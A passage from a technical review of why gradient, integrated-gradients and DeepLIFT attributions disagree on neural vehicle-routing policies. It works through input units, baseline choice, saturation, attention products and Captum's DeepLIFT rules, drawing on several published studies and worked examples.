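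If the margin between A and B is 1.0 and each extra minute on B's closing time lowers the margin by 0.05, the estimated change needed to bring it to zero is 20 minutes. The search discards changes that are inadmissible or too large, then tests the three smallest that remain by increasing each by 5%, applying it and rerunning the decision.

A test succeeds if the policy switches to the alternative or if an infeasible alternative becomes feasible. The search found a candidate of either kind at 32% to 49% of steps. It made an infeasible alternative feasible at 3% to 6% of steps for the recourse policies and never for the hard-mask policies.

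The zero rate is unsurprising, because a hard mask leaves the search no infeasible alternatives. Afifi therefore let the search consider every unvisited customer for the hard-mask policies too. The rate was still zero, because the next-best customer was almost always feasible. Afifi attributes the difference between the regimes to training under recourse rather than to the mask. This difference was measured by rerunning decisions, unlike the shift in family shares, but the gradient still determines which changes the search tries.

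### Settings the study leaves out

Afifi does not state the baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, so readers cannot tell what "over 40% time windows" is measured against. The number of integration steps is also missing, and using too few could have distorted the integrated-gradients scores.

Afifi also reports the family shares without uncertainty intervals. A 20-point lead would probably hold with a different seed, but a three-point lead might not. Afifi does not give the runner-up's share, so the size of the lead is unknown. A further check on instances with 100 customers used one seed per policy and covered deletion, alternatives and counterfactuals. Afifi does not report whether the family rankings held at that size.

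The reported gap between the chosen action and its best feasible alternative averages 1.82 to 2.29 in logits but 8.54 to 9.92 in log-probability. Under the softmax formula, the two gaps should be equal, because log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant shared by all actions. The reported logits may therefore come from before some rescaling step.

Afifi calls many of the decisions close based on the logits, which would make the chosen action typically six to ten times as likely as the alternative. But the log-probabilities imply that it was at least 5,000 times as likely.

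Released code could settle these points, but the July study doesn't link to any. It says only that the protocol works on any policy trained with the interface of RL4CO, an open-source library for learned routing. A companion paper from May, *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026), links to a public repository, but the repository is for that paper's own method.

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on small models with known behaviour, reports that Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT differs from the original design. DeepLIFT's higher attribution to "other" may therefore partly reflect the software.

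### How often methods disagree on other models

Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 looked at the set of top features, 19 at the signs, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

The resulting six measures all compare two explanations of the same prediction. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations $a$ and $b$ have in common:

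$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Two invented methods, P and Q, illustrate how the measures behave. Under the hard mask, P ranks the demand and capacity family first, then geometry, time windows and running state. Q ranks time windows first, then geometry and running state, with demand and capacity last. The table uses $k = 3$.

| Measure | What it computes | P and Q |
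|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ in both lists with the same sign | shares have no sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ in both lists with the same position and sign | shares have no sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | −0.4 |
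| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/6 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With $n$ features whose ranks differ by $d_i$, and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For P and Q, the ranks differ by 3, 0, 2 and 1, which gives a rank correlation of −0.4. Two methods can therefore have a feature agreement of two thirds even when their rankings are negatively correlated, so a claim that they "mostly agree" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

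Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models for tabular, text and image data. The tabular data included COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of loan applicants with twenty features, possibly because more features can be ranked in more ways.

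On the tabular data, the gradient and integrated gradients were consistently one of the pairs of methods that disagreed strongly. Gradient × input and integrated gradients consistently agreed. This pattern held even for logistic regression, where only multiplying by the distance from the baseline can change the ranking.

On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The gradient-based methods correlated well with each other on this task, though integrated gradients correlated least with the rest.

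On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which perturb the input and observe the output, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on the size of the unit being scored, although the two comparisons also involve different methods. Coarse units don't guarantee agreement, since Afifi's methods disagreed with only four families to rank.

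Given these experiments, the split between the gradient and integrated gradients looks ordinary. None of them included DeepLIFT, so they don't show whether its preference for "other" is ordinary too.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share, among other things, a baseline and a path. The plain gradient uses neither, so its disagreement with integrated gradients doesn't show that either method has failed. DeepLIFT can share a baseline with integrated gradients but doesn't use a path, so their disagreement isn't informative by this standard either.

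The family ranking also depended on the method in Afifi's companion paper, which compared gradient × input with a search for the smallest feasible change that alters the policy's choice. The reference answer was the family that accounted for most of that change. How often gradient × input ranked the same family first varied widely by problem. It did so in 75% of 344 cases on routing with time windows, 35% of 281 cases on the orienteering problem, in which one vehicle collects prizes within a travel budget, and all 59 cases on a scheduling problem.

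### Robot policies on which the methods agreed

Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, found much more agreement. They studied policies that control robot arms using a camera image and measurements of each arm's position and velocity. In simulation, the arms reached for a target, inserted a peg and opened a door, and a real robot performed another reaching task.

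Kim and Choi compared three attribution methods, all different from Afifi's three. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Relative Attributing Propagation pass shares of the output back through the layers. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive signals during the backward pass. Kim and Choi used several methods to check the reliability of their results because no ground truth exists for attribution scores.

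The methods broadly agreed on which inputs mattered. On door opening and the real reaching task, all three ranked joint position first, the image second and velocity last. The results differed slightly on peg insertion, but the image and position were still both important. The methods also agreed that the image's share was high at the start of a movement and then fell as position's share rose.

Kim and Choi's set-up favours this agreement. They multiplied the Guided Backpropagation scores by the input because the other two methods already include that factor implicitly. This removed the difference that separates the plain gradient from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, whereas Afifi's comparison keeps it.

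The published evidence also does not fully support the conclusion. Kim and Choi show average shares from all three methods only for door opening, omit the others for lack of space, and do not calculate a measure of agreement. Their result makes it plausible that similar methods can agree about a policy, but does not show that the plain gradient would have agreed with them.

High agreement also occurs outside robotics. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 for the overall importance of sensor channels between DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. Agreement was lower for some individual channels.

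This kind of agreement is weaker support than Kim and Choi hoped. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to score features inside a neural network. The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of intervening on those features.

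## Units of measurement and the choice of baseline

The gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of input, so its ranking of the inputs depends on their units. The rankings from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT depend on the baseline instead.

### Writing demand in percent

In the artificial formula $4d + 0.5w + r \times r$, demand $d$ has the largest gradient score, 4. If an order that fills 0.2 of the van's capacity is written as 20 percent instead, the coefficient must shrink from 4 to 0.04 to give the same result. Demand's gradient score then drops to 0.04 and its share of the total falls from 61.5% to 1.6%, so the running state ranks first, with a score of 2. Demand's integrated-gradients score is still 0.8, because 20 × 0.04 equals 0.2 × 4.

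The same thing happens with any change of units. If the new input is $\tilde{x}_i = c\,x_i$ and the user converts the baseline too, then at every point on the line between them

$$(\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = c\,(x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

and $c$ cancels. It cancels for DeepLIFT as well, because the first layer's weight shrinks by the same factor by which the distance from the baseline grows.

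The policy makes the same decisions whichever unit an input is measured in, but a slope of 4 per vanload can't be compared with a slope of 0.5 per hour because the units differ. The slopes can be made comparable by multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input over the training instances. This cancels the input units without a baseline, but the ranking then depends on how much each input varies in the training data.

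All this applies to one fixed policy whose inputs are expressed in different units. A policy trained on percentages might learn a different function, because the scale of the inputs affects training.

### How routing software scales its inputs

Routing software rescales inputs to help with training. *LRM-1B* (2025), which describes a large routing network, divides each order by the vehicle's capacity so that the remaining load stays between 0 and 1, to make training more stable. *MVMoE* (2024) and *LaT* (2026), which describe networks for many routing variants, also divide orders by capacity.

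*RL4CO* (2023) documents the library's environment for 16 routing variants, which places the depot and customers at random in a square with sides of length 1. With 50 customers, a vehicle holds 40 units, and the environment divides every order by 40. The paper describes no such rescaling for time. The day lasts 4.6, unloading takes 0.15 to 0.18, and each customer's time window stays open for 0.18 to 0.2. The window opens at a random time, late enough for a vehicle to arrive from the depot and early enough to fit the window, the unloading and the drive back before the day ends.

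The table gives typical values calculated from these ranges. It assumes orders of one to nine units, as in *LRM-1B*, *MVMoE* and *LaT*.

| Input | What one unit means | Average value | Average distance from that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | a full vehicle | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| Coordinate | the width of the map | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Closing time | 22% of the day | 2.3 | 0.8 |

This scaling favours demand under the gradient. One unit of demand is a full vehicle, more than four times the largest order, while one unit of time is only about a fifth of the day. Suppose a policy responded equally strongly to a typical variation in each of the three inputs. Its slope for an order would then be about 4.5 times its slope for a coordinate and 14 times its slope for a closing time. (Unloading times are an exception within the time-window family. They vary by only 0.03, so an equally strong response to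 them would require a very steep slope.)

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, which instead favors closing times over orders. With a baseline of zero, the average closing time is 18 times as far from its baseline as the average order. With a baseline at the averages, a closing time's typical distance is still 14 times an order's. If the slopes were roughly constant, an order would need a slope at least 14 times as steep as a closing time's to keep the larger attribution.

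Afifi generated instances with *RouteFinder*'s parameterisation, which the RL4CO environment also follows, so the July study presumably used these units. The units fit its results for the attention policies, where the gradient ranked capacity and demand first and integrated gradients ranked time windows first. But both methods ranked geometry first for the graph policies, which received the same inputs. Units can explain why the gradient tends to rank demand highly, but the rankings also depend on what each network learned.

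The units also vary between benchmarks. In one of *MVMoE*'s set-ups the day lasts 3 instead of 4.6, so a unit of time is a third of the day. Two policies could respond in the same way to closing times measured as fractions of the day and still have different gradients.

### Moving the baseline

In the artificial formula, the time window's integrated-gradients score of 1.5 depends on a baseline of zero hours until closing. If the baseline is three hours, the score is (3 − 3) × 0.5 = 0, and the running state ranks first with 1.0, followed by demand with 0.8. If the baseline is five hours, the score is −1.0. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for this term, and the gradient is 0.5 whatever the baseline.

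The formula is the same in each case, but the scores measure the contribution of three hours relative to different baselines. A baseline of zero represents a window that is about to close. A baseline of five represents a longer window, and the score is negative because the customer has less time left than that.

When inputs multiply each other, the baseline of one input also affects the score of the other. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), which integrated gradients splits evenly when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. For a general baseline $(a, b)$, the score of the first input is

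$$\text{IG}_1 = (x_1 - a)\,\frac{x_2 + b}{2},$$

so changing $b$ alters the credit for $x_1$ even if nothing about $x_1$ has changed.

A user could deliberately choose a baseline that ranks almost any family of inputs first. If the baseline is the actual instance with only the time windows altered, every other input equals its baseline value and scores zero, so the time windows get 100% of the attribution. Koenen and Wright warn that the choice of baseline can skew a visualisation towards chosen features in this way.

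Users can also change the baseline by accident. Measuring time from midnight instead of from the opening of the depot adds a constant to every time input. The gradient does not change, and neither do integrated-gradients attributions if the user shifts the baseline by the same constant. But many implementations use a baseline of zero by default, as Sarpong and Commey note, so the baseline would move from the depot's opening to midnight.

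### A baseline for a route

In the RL4CO units, setting every input to zero puts the depot and all the customers at the same point in one corner of the map. Every customer's demand is zero, and every time window opens and closes at the start of the day.

The margin between any two customers is zero at this baseline, because an encoder that treats customers alike gives identical customers identical logits. By completeness, the integrated-gradients scores then add up to the whole margin for the actual instance, which is the quantity a dispatcher wants to explain.

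Zero means something different for each family of inputs. An order of zero reasonably represents no demand, but a closing time of zero is an extreme constraint, because the van can no longer reach that customer. When a problem has no time windows, *RouteFinder* instead sets the latest time to infinity. *LaT* gives return shipments negative values, so a demand of zero there lies between a delivery and a collection.

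For map coordinates, a baseline of zero is a location, the corner at (0, 0). Rotating the map by 180 degrees moves a customer from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). The best routes don't change, and a good policy should choose the same stops, but the customer is now nine times as far from the baseline. Rotating the map has the same effect on the scores as choosing the opposite corner for the baseline.

A zero instance is also unlike anything in the policy's training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight line from such a baseline begins outside the range of the data, where training did not constrain the network's slopes. Integrated gradients includes those slopes in its average along the line.

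The average instance improves on this for orders and time windows, giving each customer an order of 0.125 and a window around the middle of the day. But because the locations are random, averaging many maps puts the depot and every customer at the centre, leaving no distances for the policy to use. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem with photographs, where the average of a large collection is a uniform grey.

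An average baseline also changes which customers get high scores. A customer with an average closing time will get a score close to zero for that feature, even if the policy would react strongly to a change in it. The score is useful for seeing what sets this customer apart, but it is a poor guide to whether the policy uses closing times.

The third option is to average over many real instances. Expected gradients draws a baseline $x'$ from the data and a random point on the line, and repeats this many times:

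$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Scores averaged over several baselines add up to the actual output minus the average output over those baselines. For a linear term, averaging the scores gives the same result as using the average baseline. In the artificial formula, the time window scores 1.0 with a baseline of one hour and −1.0 with a baseline of five. These average 0, which is also the score with a baseline of three. For a nonlinear term, the results can differ. If the running state $r$ is 1, it scores 1 with a baseline of 0 and −3 with a baseline of 2. These average −1, while the average baseline of 1 gives 0.

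A real instance used as a baseline has realistic distances and time windows, though a point halfway between two instances may still be unrealistic. In routing, customer 17 in one instance has no natural counterpart in another, so pairing customers by number is arbitrary, and a different numbering would give different lines between instances and different scores. Averaging over enough random instances should even out these differences, but it requires many more passes through the network.

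None of these three baselines is right for every purpose. Real instances seem the best default for comparing families, because the other two reduce the map to a single point.

### Simulations in which the right contributions were known

Koenen and Wright tested how much scaling and baselines matter on data for which they knew the true contribution of each input. They sort attribution methods into four groups:

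| Group | Examples | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Change in output per unit of input |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation | Contribution relative to a reference built into the method, often zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a baseline the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | Contribution relative to the average over many baselines |

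The last group takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

Koenen and Wright trained a network on four simulated inputs and found that the integrated-gradients scores depended on the baseline. Scores for the input $X_2$, which averages 2, lay around 2 with a zero baseline but around 0 when the baseline was the average of each input. DeepLIFT gave such similar results that they plotted only integrated gradients.

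Koenen and Wright then varied how they scaled the network's numerical inputs. They left the inputs unscaled, divided them by the largest absolute value, or converted them to z-scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each simulation had twelve inputs with equally strong effects, which were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. Over 200 repetitions, they correlated each input's scores with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases.

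When the inputs were converted to z-scores, most of the methods agreed well with the true contributions and with each other. When the inputs were not centred, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate, especially for the more complicated effects. Using each input's average as the baseline fixed this for the reference-based methods, which makes sense because centring makes the average zero.

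The plain gradient failed under every form of scaling, and its correlations were negative for some categorical inputs. The test almost guarantees failure for linear effects, because their slope is the same in every test case and so cannot vary with the contribution, however accurately the network has learned it.

The agreement among the other methods is also narrower than it sounds. In these simulations the output is a sum of separate effects, $F(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, and integrated gradients then gives each input

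$$\text{IG}_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

A different baseline shifts all of an input's scores by the same constant, which doesn't affect their correlation with the true contributions but can change how the inputs rank. For example, two inputs with a slope of 1 and values of 0.5 and 2 score 0.5 and 2 with a zero baseline, so the second ranks first. With baselines of 0 and 2, they score 0.5 and 0, so the order reverses. The correlations with the true contributions are perfect in both cases. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that the methods disagree again once the scores become ranks, which is the comparison that matters for a family ranking.

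### Where the plain gradient did well

In another simulation, Koenen and Wright tested only whether a method could separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. They gave the network twenty inputs, ten of which had no effect on the outcome, and counted how many of the ten relevant ones were among the ten inputs with the highest absolute scores.

The gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical inputs, even when the network had little training data. It also did exceptionally well on nonlinear effects with limited data, though Shapley-based methods did better on large samples. Methods with a single baseline were noticeably weaker, even though they had done well in the tests of contribution.

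With a single baseline, a relevant input whose value is close to the baseline scores almost zero, and an irrelevant input with a little noise in its slope can score higher. The gradient of a linear effect does not vanish near the baseline. Averaging over many baselines also helps, because an input is unlikely to be close to all of them.

For a routing policy, this suggests using the gradient to check whether the policy responds to time windows at all, since an input that the policy ignores has a gradient of zero in any unit. The gradient is less suited to checking whether the policy responds more to time windows than to demand, because the answer changes with the units.

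### How much of the disagreement baselines explain

Koenen and Wright conclude that, apart from the plain gradient and a few other exceptions, methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Their simulations support this for the kind of data they used. They note that the inputs were uncorrelated, the effects did not interact, and they trained only dense networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next.

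Routing breaks all three conditions. In the RL4CO environment, a window closes 0.18 to 0.2 after it opens, so the opening time nearly determines the closing time. A stop's window also cannot open before the van could reach it directly from the depot, so time windows depend partly on the stop's distance from the depot. Whether a stop is feasible depends jointly on the size of its order and the remaining load. Attention layers multiply activations, so changing one input's baseline can change the scores of other inputs by amounts that vary from case to case.

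Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also disagreed about the attention policies in the routing study. One ranked time windows first and the other ranked "other" first, and baselines may not explain this at all. If Afifi gave both methods the same baseline, as would be natural, the baseline cannot be the whole reason. The difference between the gradient and integrated gradients is much easier to attribute to units and distances.

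Sarpong and Commey call dependence on a baseline a modelling choice, not a defect. They see a failure only if researchers do not state their baseline or present the resulting scores as the one correct attribution. They cite Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in which switching between a zero baseline and an average baseline could reverse the sign of most feature attributions for the same input.

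Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before reporting that they disagree. The next steps are to compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then to measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. By this standard, the disagreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in the routing study is still unresolved, because the study does not report the baseline or the number of integration steps. Reporting both would make the scores interpretable, though a dispatcher would still have to decide which comparison to ask for.

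### Replacement values in flood maps

The same problem appears in methods that use no gradients at all. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one small patch of an image at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the flooded area. The replacement plays the role of the baseline, and they compared five kinds:

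- the lowest value in the image,
- the average value of dry land in the image,
- a random value typical of the patch's surroundings,
- a patch from another image,
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

Water reflects little of the radar signal back and appears dark, so replacing a patch of land with the lowest value inserts something that looks like water instead of neutrally deleting information. With this replacement, dry land looked more important than water in all five of the groups into which Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the scenes. A closing time of zero has a similar flaw because it represents a customer who is out of reach.

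With the average value of land as the baseline, patches of water counted as evidence against flooding in one group of scenes with extensive water, but as evidence for it in another. Using shuffled pixels as the baseline highlighted the shorelines instead.

Schlegel and Hänsch also replaced patches with pieces of other images. Averaged over repeated draws, the resulting maps were close to those from the land average. They attribute this to land dominating the dataset, which made most random pieces look like land. An average and a sample of real data can thus give much the same explanation when the data are fairly uniform. This is less likely with route instances, because averaging them removes all the distances.

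Schlegel and Hänsch also deleted regions in order of their scores to test which explanation best matched the network's behaviour. With scores based on the lowest value, the predictions barely worsened until the water was deleted, which in two groups of scenes happened only after 85% to 95% of the regions had been removed. With scores based on the land average, the predictions worsened sharply within the first 10% of deletions in one group but much later in others. No replacement value consistently gave the most faithful explanation.

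Even the deletion test required choosing what to replace the deleted input with. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there. They switched to replacing water with average land and land with average water.

The study used images and replaced patches outright, so its numbers are not evidence about routing policies. Its method of changing only the reference values and holding everything else fixed does show how to test whether a ranking depends on the baseline. Afifi reports one set of family shares per method, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether the time windows would still lead under integrated gradients with a different baseline.

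## Saturation, products and attention layers

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can rank different input families first even when they use the same baseline. They agree on linear functions but handle nonlinear functions differently, because the slope of a nonlinear function depends on where a method measures it.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, so that a further increase in the input barely changes the output. One example is

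$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x},$$

which rises steeply from 0 at $x = 0$ and is almost flat at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.993. The gradient there is $5e^{-5}$, or 0.034. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.993, since with a single input completeness allows only one score. DeepLIFT also gives 0.993 if the software applies the Rescale rule to the exponential.

The input $x$ could be the time to spare before a customer's window closes. The first hour matters a lot to a policy, but a sixth hardly matters. A gradient of 0.034 means that more spare time would barely make the customer more attractive, while a score of 0.993 means that the existing spare time accounts for nearly all of the output.

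Saturation can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Consider the output $1 - e^{-5x} + 0.2y$, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. The gradient assigns 14% of the attribution to $x$ and 86% to $y$, while integrated gradients assigns 83% to $x$ and 17% to $y$. Units and distance from the baseline don't explain the reversal, because they are the same for both inputs.

Several inputs can also saturate an output together. If an order is too large for the van and its time window closes too early, fixing only one of these problems still doesn't let the van serve the customer, so both inputs may have a gradient near zero. Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a network that recognises handwritten digits when they compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in output. Deleting pixels in the order ranked by occlusion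 changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that some pixels that mattered little individually had a large effect as a group.

### Saturated logits

Routing policies have saturating functions in several places. In the attention model of Kool and colleagues, the decoder computes a raw score $z_a$ for each customer and then squeezes it into the range from −10 to 10:

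$$u_a = 10 \tanh z_a.$$

The slope of this function is 10 at a raw score of 0, 4.2 at 1 and only 0.1 at 3.

When the gradient is taken of a single logit, this clipping multiplies every input's score by the same factor, so the inputs' shares don't change. The margin is the difference between two logits, and one may be on a much flatter part of the curve than the other. Suppose A's raw score is $3d$ and B's is $w$, where $d$ is A's order, $w$ is B's closing time, and both equal 1. The logits are then 9.95 and 7.62, and the margin is 2.33.

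| Input | Gradient | Share | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's order | 0.30 | 7% | 9.95 | 57% |
| B's closing time | −4.20 | 93% | −7.62 | 43% |

The gradient of the margin mostly describes B, the customer the van did not choose, because A's logit is already close to its limit.

A flat slope would also cause errors in the routing study's search for small changes. The search divides the margin by the slope, so it would estimate that A's order must fall by 2.33/0.30, or about 7.9. Afifi discards any candidate whose change exceeds five times the input's size (or five, for inputs smaller than one), so the search would drop this one. But reducing the order from 1 to 0.33 is enough to make the two customers tie. Afifi acknowledges that the reported success rates are lower bounds.

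Clipping could explain why the study's gaps between the chosen action and its best alternative are about 2 in logits but about 9 in log-probability, though Afifi does not mention it. Clipping turns raw scores of 2 and 0 into logits of 9.6 and 0. If the study's attributions explain the raw scores, saturation from clipping does not affect them.

Softmax also saturates. With two feasible customers, the slope of A's probability with respect to the margin is $p_A(1 - p_A)$, which is 0.20 at a margin of 1 but 0.0001 at a margin of 9. The original DeepLIFT code on GitHub computes attributions for the logits by default, which avoids this final softmax but not the softmax inside each attention layer.

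### Why the wiring affects DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT uses only the two ends of the line between the baseline and the input. In a chain of functions with one input each, this loses nothing, because the ratios cancel:

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} \times \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

Problems can arise when one neuron combines several inputs, as in $F_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b))$ and $F_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b))$, the two equal functions that DeepLIFT scores differently at $a = 3$, $b = 1$.

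At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from zero to the inputs, $a$ is $3\alpha$ and $b$ is $\alpha$. In both networks, the outer ReLU stays off until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. Over the second half of the line, the slope is 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to $a$ and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 to $b$ in both networks.

In $F_1$, DeepLIFT's multiplier of 0.5 for the outer ReLU happens to equal the fraction of the line on which the ReLU is active. In $F_2$, the outer ReLU's input starts at 0, falls below 0 and then rises to 1. DeepLIFT calculates a multiplier of 1 from the two endpoints, as if the ReLU had been active throughout.

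DeepLIFT lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, so it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation of integrated gradients that replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with its average slope. The two methods can disagree because the chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes.

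### Products

Ancona and colleagues' analysis of DeepLIFT covers networks in which inputs are added and then passed through functions of one variable. It excludes networks that multiply activations together. They show the problem with the function

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \times \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At (3, 1) the output is 2, and with a zero baseline the scores should add up to 2. The Rescale multiplier of the left ReLU is 2/3, and the ordinary derivative of the product with respect to that ReLU's output is the other factor, 1. The score of $x_1$ is 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and the score of $x_2$ is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. Each input receives credit for the whole product, so the scores add up to 4 instead of 2.

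Integrated gradients assigns 1.33 to $x_1$ and 0.67 to $x_2$, which add up to 2. The split is uneven because the left ReLU is off for the first third of the line, so more of $x_1$'s effect on the output comes late, when $x_2$ is already large.

A different rule for products can restore completeness without any integration. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's two values:

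$$\text{score of } p = (p - p')\,\frac{q + q'}{2}, \qquad \text{score of } q = (q - q')\,\frac{p + p'}{2}.$$

For $h$, this gives 1 to each input. The total is now correct, but the split still differs from the one integrated gradients gives. The two methods can therefore both pass a completeness check and disagree.

Ancona and colleagues recommend avoiding the standard form of DeepLIFT in networks with such products. They note that other researchers obtained interesting results on recurrent networks after adjusting the multiplication rule in layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method.

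Attention layers contain the same kind of product. Such a layer gives each customer a weight, multiplies it by a vector computed from that customer's data (the value), and adds up the results. With two customers, and a value of zero for the second, the output is

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} \times v,$$

where $s$ is the difference between their attention scores and $v$ is the value of the first. At $s = 5$ and $v = 1$, the weight is 0.993 and so is the output. The baseline sets $s$ and $v$ to zero.

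| Method | Score of $s$ | Score of $v$ | Sum | Share of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.131 | 0.863 | 0.993 | 13% |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary derivatives throughout | 0.033 | 0.993 | 1.027 | 3% |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale for the weight, ordinary derivative for the product | 0.493 | 0.993 | 1.487 | 33% |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale for the weight, averaging rule for the product | 0.247 | 0.747 | 0.993 | 25% |

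In this example, $s$ determines where the attention goes and $v$ determines what the layer passes on. If time windows drove $s$ and orders drove $v$, the share of attribution given to time windows would range from 1% to 33% across the rows. Three of the rows are labelled DeepLIFT and differ only in which operations the software treats specially.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks also rescale activations between layers to keep them in a steady range. Layer normalisation does this for each vector separately, by subtracting the mean of its components and dividing by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the input, so this is another nonlinear step.

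A simplified version divides a component by the length of its vector:

$$y = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}.$$

At (3, 4) the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, and multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is zero at every input because scaling both components by the same positive factor leaves $y$ unchanged, so the output has no slope in that direction. With a zero baseline, a version of DeepLIFT that uses ordinary derivatives here would give scores that add up to zero instead of 0.6.

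Integrated gradients has a different difficulty with this function, whose output is 0.6 along the line from zero to (3, 4) except at the start. Software usually adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which turns the jump at the start into a steep rise. The scores then depend on slopes very close to the baseline, so the sum must include enough points there to capture them.

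The loss is less extreme in a real network. A layer with biases usually comes before the normalisation, so a baseline of zeros is no longer all zeros when it reaches the normalisation. Batch normalisation, a common alternative, uses fixed averages after training, so it is linear and all the methods can handle it exactly.

### What Captum's DeepLIFT overrides

DeepLIFT's accuracy on such a network therefore depends on the software's list of special rules. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation describes its scores as comparable in quality to those from integrated gradients and recommends it for large datasets because it is faster.

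In PyTorch, the framework Captum builds on, a programmer can add a ReLU to a network as a module (a named component) or call it as a function. Captum's *FAQ* warns that DeepLIFT needs modules and does not work properly with function calls. It also tells users not to use the same module twice in a network. Captum's code stops with an error when it detects such reuse, so reuse should rarely distort the scores unnoticed.

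As of June 2026, Captum's source code covers more than the FAQ describes. According to a comment in the code, DeepLIFT support was historically based on modules, and a newer component also intercepts common function calls. Any operation outside that component's lists keeps its ordinary derivative.

| Operation | Treatment in the June 2026 code |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU and some other activations | Rescale |
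| Exponential, square, inverse square root | Rescale |
| Product of two quantities that both depend on the input, including matrix products | Averaging rule |
| Quotient of two such quantities | Symmetric split between the two |
| Softmax called as a function | Separate rules for its exponential and its division |
| Built-in layer normalisation, fused attention, logarithm | Ordinary derivative |

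The averaging rule changes which input DeepLIFT ranks first in the artificial formula $4d + 0.5w + r \times r$. The June 2026 code gives each of the two factors a multiplier of 0.5, so the running state scores 1.0 instead of 2.0, whether the network computes a product or a square. DeepLIFT then ranks the time window first, as integrated gradients does. It previously ranked the running state first because of the older treatment of products.

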